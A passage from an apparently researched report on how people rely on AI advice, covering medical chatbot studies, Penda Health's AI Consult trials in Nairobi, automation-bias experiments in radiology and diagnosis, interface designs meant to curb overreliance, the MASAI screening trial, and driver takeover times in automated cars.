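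The researchers examined about 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often left out important details or got them wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain. One mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room. In other cases the chatbot named the right condition, but the participant did not notice it or had forgotten it by the end of the conversation. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from users.

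Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". This fits the diagnoses, where accuracy was 60 percentage points lower when people used the models than when the models worked alone. It fits less well for the choice of action, such as whether to call an ambulance, which usually matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. The models alone chose the wrong action in almost 44% of cases, and accuracy fell only about another 12 points when people used them. Even if every participant had described the symptoms perfectly and followed the advice exactly, they would still have made the wrong choice more than four times in ten.

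The scenarios were invented, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out to CNA that people might describe their own symptoms differently from symptoms they have just read about. A person in real pain may remember more, or may panic and write less.

### Tests of newer models

OpenAI told CNA, citing internal data, that the models now behind ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions than the one in the Oxford trial, which it has retired. The GP writing in Business Standard addressed this kind of argument, saying that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

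ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, did poorly when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. They varied the details of each case in 16 ways, which gave 960 responses. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that it recommended too little care in 52% of the emergencies. *CARE-Bench* adds that it recommended too much care in 65% of the cases that people could safely have managed at home. A recent model had better results in a respiratory study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. Of the three models tested, GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of clinically acceptable answers and agreed best with the correct triage level, but all three made major safety errors.

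These studies tested models on written cases rather than in conversations with members of the public. They support the claim that newer models can still misjudge urgency. They did not test whether people now describe their symptoms more fully or understand the replies better, and no published repeat of the Oxford trial with newer models seems to have answered that question. The Oxford group said in February 2026 that it was planning a similar study in other countries and languages.

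Designers could have the chatbot ask for the missing details. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a "Wayfinding AI" that asks about the person's situation before it answers. Across four studies with 163 participants, people valued such questions even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns. In a randomised comparison, participants who did not know which version they were using rated the Wayfinding AI more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. Asking questions directly addresses the problem in the headache example. But the ratings are closer to a measure of trust than of appropriate reliance, and a friendly interview could also make people more willing to accept bad advice.

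### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave a language model to trained staff instead of patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship and treat everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure. The tool, AI Consult, checks the officers' notes for mistakes. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent home an infant with an abnormal heart sound if the tool had not checked her work. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

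The version that Penda introduced in February 2024 gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. An audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice, so Penda concentrated on when and how the advice appeared.

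In the new version, which Penda launched in January 2025, the software runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. Clinicians see one of three signals:

- A green tick means that the model found no problem.
- A yellow bell indicates a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up indicates a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but may leave the decision unchanged.

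Penda arrived at this arrangement by trying alternatives. It first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change it. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda chose to give red alerts for missing vital signs because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis. It decided against red alerts for most gaps in the patient's history because they came up too often for clinicians to act on.

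Penda randomly chose which clinicians got the tool. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had it with 18,990 visits to clinicians who did not. The software also ran in the background for the second group without showing them alerts, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared.

The alerts made little difference in the first weeks, when 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then sped up the software, which had become slow when many clinicians used it at once. To support its use, respected clinicians coached their colleagues, managers discussed cases in which an alert had helped, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

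Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The error rates below for March and April 2025 are calculated from the relative reductions in errors and the numbers of visits per avoided error that Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
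|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

Korom and colleagues take the larger effects after the first month as evidence that active support helped. That is plausible for diagnosis and treatment, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the effect on tests did not grow. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its instructions in the meantime.

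The ratings may also overstate the improvement in care, because the doctors saw only the written record. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write it down would look worse than one who did. Longer notes could therefore explain some of the large drop in history-taking errors. Two doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

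In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, so satisfaction is not always a sign of good treatment. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

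Two patients died after the software raised correct alerts that their clinicians either could not see or may not have seen. The first, a young adult with chest pain, saw a clinician who did not have the tool. The software was running silently and had flagged the need for a closer examination. The second, an infant with low oxygen in the AI group, died early in the rollout after the software issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. Red alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.

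OpenAI, which made the underlying GPT-4o model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Several of its employees were co-authors. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much a sponsor can bias the result, but an independently funded trial would be more convincing.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

*Nature Medicine* published such a trial on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre whose staff took part. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the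 researchers held stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore does not establish a benefit, but it does not rule out a modest one either, because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures and would have needed far more patients to detect a smaller effect.

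The records again looked better with the tool. In 2,000 visits judged by expert reviewers, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 70% higher. Treatment of fever, high blood pressure and malnutrition did not differ measurably between the groups, so better notes may not always have reflected better care.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts from ordinary work. The experts considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's decision about the advice was unjustified in 716 cases.

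Most of those unjustified decisions must have been underreliance. Even if all 195 cases of full compliance were unjustified, clinicians would still have wrongly departed from some or all of the advice in 521 cases. The experts rated the advice neutral or worse in at most 82 of these. That leaves at least 439 cases in which clinicians did not fully follow advice that the experts considered sound. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, unlike the earlier rollout, which included coaching and comparisons between colleagues.

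More pressure to follow alerts would also have a drawback. In the earlier study, the doctors who rated the notes found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert about the diagnosis. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting up all medication. Penda's rate of unresolved alerts, like a count of dismissed sepsis alerts, doesn't distinguish sensible overrides from ignored warnings. Using it as a target rewards clinicians for agreeing with an alert whether or not it is right. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts as the weeks went by, which may mean that they had learned better practice or just what to write in a note to avoid an alert.

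### Better models or a better fit

OpenAI describes the main obstacle to using AI in medicine as a "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them. On this view, AI Consult worked because Penda fitted it to the clinicians' routine. A sceptic could reply that it worked because models had improved. The Thai system dates from 2018, while Penda used a far more capable kind of software. OpenAI reports that its models' scores on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and the later o3.

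AI Consult and the Oxford study both used GPT-4o, so a better model can't explain why AI Consult did better than the Oxford chatbots. The interface isn't necessarily the reason either, because the studies also differed in their users and in what they measured. Penda's users were trained clinicians who knew which symptoms to record and were judged by the errors in their notes, whereas the Oxford participants were mostly untrained people judged on a decision about an invented illness. A clinical officer would probably have described the headache properly to an ordinary chatbot too.

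The model behind Penda's tool must have changed along with the workflow when automatic alerts replaced the button, because the first version went live three months before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Comparing the two versions therefore cannot isolate the effect of the workflow. The best evidence for fit comes from within the 2025 rollout, when the share of visits with unresolved red alerts halved among clinicians with the tool and barely moved in the other group, even though the same model processed both groups' records. Something about the faster software, the revised instructions and the support from colleagues made clinicians act on the tool's advice more often, although the study did not separate their effects.

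The randomised trial found no clear improvement in patients' health, so there is not yet much benefit to patients for either explanation to account for. Better models would still help where workflow can do little. A system that could read dimmer photographs would have spared Thai patients some journeys, and the Oxford chatbots needed to be better at assessing urgency as well as at conversation.

Penda valued GPT-4o partly for its speed, and judged that fast answers mattered more than the extra ability of reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. A slower model might find more mistakes in test cases but prevent fewer in the clinic if its warning arrives when the patient is already at the pharmacy.

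## Wrong advice to clinicians and what reduces its pull

When Penda's clinicians mishandled a red alert, they had usually ignored good advice. The opposite mistake, following bad advice, is harder to study in a working clinic, because a good tool seldom makes serious errors and nobody knows at the time which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore choose cases with a known answer, attach wrong advice to some of them, and compare clinicians' accuracy on those cases with and without the advice. They measure automation bias as the drop in accuracy.

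### Agreement and bias

The unaided comparison matters because people also make mistakes without help. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with an AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. With the AI, inexperienced readers recorded some suspicion in 23 of their 30 readings of these scans, so a simple count of agreement would put automation bias at 77%. Without the AI, they recorded suspicion in 11 of 30, so the false marks account for only about 12 of the 23. Very experienced readers recorded suspicion in 11 of 30 readings both with and without the AI, so the false marks apparently had no effect on them.

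Some researchers still simply count how often clinicians agree with wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, classed every response that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias.

Clinicians can change their minds after seeing AI advice without being biased by it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees rated mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Some changed their rating after seeing the AI's output, and their reasons were fairly evenly split between noticing a finding they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. A trainee who looks at the image again and agrees with the AI has checked the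 evidence, unlike one who simply defers. When trainees changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

### Experiments with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

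| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did about equally well when the advice was right, so experience made a clear difference only when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also more inclined than the others to follow advice that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. In a screening programme, this could bring more healthy women back for tests.

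These figures probably overstate the harm from wrong advice, because nobody read the mammograms unaided. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% correctly on their own, then right advice raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, wrong advice lowered it by about 40, and the 60-point gap in the table combines the two effects. The errors were also far more common than in real systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. It isn't clear in which direction the high error rate affected the result, since readers may grow suspicious when they notice frequent errors but less watchful when a system is almost always right.

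*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did include an unaided comparison. Its participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They were 73.0% accurate on two cases without AI. They also saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3.

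At those rates, the benefit of the AI would disappear if about one case in five received a biased prediction, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) is roughly 0.20. This is only an illustration, because a real model's errors may be more or less convincing than those in the experiment.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who know how language models fail would resist the models' bad advice. They ran the randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors received the model's unmodified recommendations, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors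 in three of the cases.

Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these scores average all six cases and the loss fell entirely on the three with errors, scores on those three dropped by about 28 points. Looking at the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

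Like the mammogram study, this trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no unaided group. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that all the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. The trial does show that the course was not enough to protect them from wrong advice.

An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. This effect is closer to complacency than to automation bias. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

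Doctors may defer to AI no more than they do to human experts. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Reminding clinicians that advice comes from a computer may therefore do little, and it would be better to help them judge the advice itself.

### Explanations

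An explanation is supposed to let clinicians reject an AI's answer when the reason behind it is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning about half their participants to see image-based explanations with the predictions. Some explanations of the biased model clearly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

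The explanations did not clearly help. The biased model lowered accuracy from the unaided level by 9.1 percentage points with explanations and 11.3 points without them. The confidence interval for the effect of adding explanations ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The standard model raised accuracy by 4.4 points with explanations and 2.9 without. A highlighted region shows where a model's evidence came from, but the clinician still has to work out whether that evidence bears on the diagnosis. Sánchez also points out that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

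Other imaging research has found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was too small to distinguish from chance.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so its favourable results cannot show whether explanations reduce overreliance. In such a study, an explanation that made people more likely to follow any advice would look just as good as one that improved their judgement.

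Sánchez hypothesises that explanations work better where checking them is much easier than doing the whole task. During a colonoscopy, an AI can flag a possible growth on the video, and the doctor can look at that spot. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, this kind of software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a chatbot's written diagnosis, however, can take as much reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently. No trial has tested the hypothesis by varying ease of checking while keeping the task the same. It would also explain why long explanations are poorly suited to a busy clinic, since they take time to read on every case but may not make the answer easier to check.

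### Displayed confidence

A confidence display should help clinicians focus their effort on the cases most likely to need it. For this to work, the stated confidence has to match the AI's accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers marked "90% confident" are right. If a wrong answer has a high confidence rating, the clinician has another reason to accept it.

The best recent evidence comes from a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors, planted deliberately. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour.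 Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If planted errors reduced these physicians' performance as much as in the 2025 trial, the display recovered roughly half of the loss. That comparison is loose because the language model and participants were different. It is also unclear whether the benchmark figure contributed anything, since the same physicians saw both parts of the display.

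The ratings were closer to a second opinion than to a measure of ChatGPT's own confidence. Other models may detect an error fairly easily when a researcher has inserted it into a recommendation. They may do worse on errors that a language model makes naturally, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. A trial with naturally occurring errors would therefore be a harder and more useful test.

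Clinicians can read a coloured light at a glance, although the hospital has to run several models to produce it. Alert fatigue may be the larger problem in practice, if many of the amber and red lights are false alarms.

### Deciding first, waiting and asking

Designers can also change when the advice appears, so that people have to think before accepting it. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested three of them:

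- Deciding first. The participant gives an answer, sees the AI's advice and may then revise. This should keep the AI's answer from becoming the starting point and make any disagreement obvious.
- Waiting. The advice appears after 30 seconds, during which the participant can form a view.
- Asking. The advice appears only if the participant clicks a button, on the theory that people pay more attention to something they have requested.

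The study's 199 participants were members of the public recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the questions. For comparison, some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its advice and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw how confident the AI was when it was unsure.

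| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

People who saw wrong advice immediately chose the right ingredient 41 percentage points less often than people working alone. The forcing functions recovered 19 of those points but did not improve overall accuracy, probably because they also made people less likely to accept correct advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages in the table imply that, with forcing functions, people's accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to about 67%. On Schemmer and colleagues' measures, the forcing functions seem to have raised self-reliance but somewhat lowered AI reliance. This trade-off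 could still be worthwhile in a hospital if the AI's errors are more dangerous than the errors it prevents.

The three forcing functions did not differ measurably, and adding a statement of confidence to the explanation made no measurable difference either. With so little evidence to rank the designs, a hospital might choose between them on cost.

Clinicians who decide first have to work through every case before getting any help, so the AI can improve their answers but saves them little time. A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to a session of 100 mammograms, unless readers could use the time to examine the image. Delays had caused trouble earlier in the Thai clinics and at Penda.

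Showing advice only on request interrupts clinicians least, but they may not request it when they need it, as Penda found with the first version of AI Consult. Clinicians who do ask for advice may not read it critically. The doctors in the 2025 trial chose to consult the language model, and the planted errors still misled them.

Participants rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex than those that showed advice immediately. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most from forcing functions, although they also preferred the simpler designs. A hospital that chose an interface by surveying its staff might therefore pick one that does little to protect them from errors.

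Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing functions only where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. For example, a radiology system could show most results immediately but ask for an independent reading when an image is unlike those the developers tested the AI on. Identifying those cases in advance is difficult. Their study used photographs of meals, so it cannot establish how much a forcing function would help a doctor, though they expect their findings to carry over because experts also take mental shortcuts.

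### The argument that a human check makes AI safe

Sánchez names mandatory human oversight as one of the safeguards that people most often propose for medical AI. The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. A clinician sees the AI's output before anyone acts on it and is free to overrule it.
2. The clinician can tell when the output is wrong.
3. The clinician overrules wrong output and accepts the rest.
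4. Therefore, the clinician and the AI together make fewer mistakes than either would alone.

Hospitals can usually guarantee that clinicians are free to overrule the AI, as participants in all the experiments above were. But this freedom helps little when the AI misses a cancer, because a clinician who sees no mark on the image has no particular finding to question.

The experiments give much less support to the claim that clinicians can tell when the AI's output is wrong. Even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in fewer than half the cases where the advice was wrong. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI. Clinicians also can't detect some failures from any single case. For example, a nurse who sees one sepsis alert at a time can't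 tell how many cases the model misses.

Clinicians also reject correct output. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians could have done much better by adopting more of its answers. The researchers did not measure why the model didn't help them more, and some physicians may have asked it poor questions rather than dismissed good answers.

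Five radiology societies also note, in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, that recent studies cast doubt on whether a human and an AI will reliably catch each other's errors. The broadest test of the conclusion is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

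Vaccaro and colleagues express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about five points. On average, people working with an AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

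The result depended on the kind of task. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did somewhat better (g = 0.19). Only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Rating a mammogram and choosing a diagnosis from a list are both decision tasks.

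It mattered even more which party was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
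|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human checking becomes less effective as AI improves, because a person who could not have reached the right answer alone will also struggle to recognise it. This would weaken the argument that human checking makes AI safe, which people tend to use most when they want to introduce a powerful new system.

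Average performance is not the same as safety. A doctor who slightly reduces average accuracy might still stop the one recommendation that would have killed a patient, and an average score might not show this. Hospitals also often do not know whether the clinician or the AI performs better on their own patients, as Epic's first sepsis model showed. These are good reasons to keep a clinician involved, but they do not show that the clinician will usually notice the AI's errors. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch errors should measure how often they do.

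More capable AI has not yet changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain.

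The 2024 review found no significant effect from explanations or displays of confidence, but in the 2026 review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. People may have learned to use explanations well. Alternatively, explanations may persuade people to follow an AI that is usually more accurate than they are, which would raise average accuracy even if people became no better at spotting its mistakes.

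The 2026 review also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain this. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that divided tasks this way, too few to draw a conclusion.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a division of work between AI and radiologists in a real screening programme where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, an AI gave each examination a risk score, and two radiologists read those with higher scores while one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious findings on the images.

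The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to the usual double reading, as HealthDay (2026) reports. The final analysis by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, concerned interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Sánchez brings together the main results:

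| | AI-supported reading | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers while cutting the number of readings by 44%. Specificity did not fall, so finding more cancers did not lead to many more false alarms.

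The interval cancers are the most relevant result for automation bias. If radiologists had become careless about images that the AI scored as low risk, or had overlooked cancers that it did not mark, more women should have developed symptoms before their next screening. The trial found no such increase. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because of the AI, as the readers in the eye-tracking study did, but any such misses did not outweigh the benefits.

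ecancer reports that AI-supported screening reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12% (1.55 versus 1.76). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial does not establish that interval cancers became less common. The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was not appreciably worse, and the data support that.

With roughly 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported reading found about 74 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening would probably have found some of the remaining cancers, and treating those earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would have led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it cannot show how many were of each kind.

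The MASAI trial is a strong reason not to conclude from experiments with planted errors that AI advice does more harm than good. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, whereas MASAI measured the effect of a working system at its natural error rate. But MASAI compared AI-supported radiologists with pairs of radiologists and did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the remaining human readings improved on the AI. It also did not test how well radiologists read without AI after getting used to it, which has been a concern with endoscopists.

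The arrangement in Sweden also depended less on radiologists being willing to overrule the AI. Part of the AI's role was to identify which images would benefit most from a second reader, which did not require radiologists to accept or reject a diagnosis. The trial did not separate the effect of this triage from that of the marks on the images. A screening programme could do so by using the risk scores to assign readers in two groups but showing the marks to readers in only one group.

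## Handing control back to a driver

Under partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the driver does not have to watch the road the whole time. The car drives itself under set conditions, such as dense traffic on a motorway, and the driver may read messages or watch a film but must take over when the car signals them to, which is called a takeover request. In principle this makes appropriate reliance easier, because the car signals when the driver should stop relying on it. But the car has to detect its limits early enough, and the driver has to resume driving in the time left.

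Control can also pass between car and person in other ways:

| | Who starts it | Who is driving meanwhile | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned takeover request | The car, for example before a motorway exit | The car | The car brings itself to a stop |
| Abrupt system exit | The car, when it fails or meets something it cannot handle | The driver, at once | Nobody is driving |
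| Driver's override | The driver, by steering, braking or accelerating | The driver, sometimes with the car still controlling the rest | The car carries on |
| Call to a remote assistant | A driverless car that is unsure how to proceed | The car, often while standing still | The car waits |

Some takeover requests are unplanned, for instance when lane markings disappear. They give the driver less notice than planned ones, but a Level 3 car should still keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond.

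### Seconds and metres

The time budget is the time between the signal to take over and the point where the car reaches its limit, such as an obstacle or the end of the road it can handle. Takeover time is how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button after the signal. Takeover quality is how safely the driver then controls the car. Researchers can judge it by how hard the driver brakes or swerves and how close the car comes to a collision.

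Suppose a driver is reading a phone as the car approaches a closed lane. The driver has to notice the takeover signal, look up, understand that the lane is closed, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act. A driver in a hurry can grab the wheel before understanding what is ahead. The takeover time is then short, but the driver may swerve into another car.

At 120 km/h a car covers 100 metres in 3 seconds and 333 metres in 10. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to start braking, which is about average in experiments, travels 90 metres in that time. If the obstacle was 100 metres away, braking hard (8 m/s²) over the last 10 metres slows the car only to about 111 km/h before it hits. If the obstacle was 333 metres away, the driver still has more than 240 metres left and needs about 70 to stop.

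### What slows drivers down

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times from these experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the experiments to separate the influences on takeover time. The standard case in the table is a driver of a Level 3 car who is looking at a fixed screen when an audible request comes, with a collision no more than about eight seconds away and no other traffic to consider. Each other row changes one condition.

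| Condition | Average takeover time | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 2.15 s | 72 m |
| No visual task | 1.95 s | 65 m |
| Device held in the hand | 2.71 s | 90 m |
| No sound with the request | 2.66 s | 89 m |
| Vibration as well as sound | 1.80 s | 60 m |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 s | 86 m |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s | 114 m |

Holding a device delays a driver's return to control more than looking at one does. In experiments that compared the two directly, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. One likely reason is that moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the request. A driver watching a film can easily miss a purely visual request, such as a light on the dashboard. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster when the request included sound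 or vibration, although few experiments made that comparison.

Drivers also responded about one second faster on their second takeover. Most of the experiments tested the same people more than once, so the averages may underestimate how long a driver would take to respond to a first request after months of uneventful journeys.

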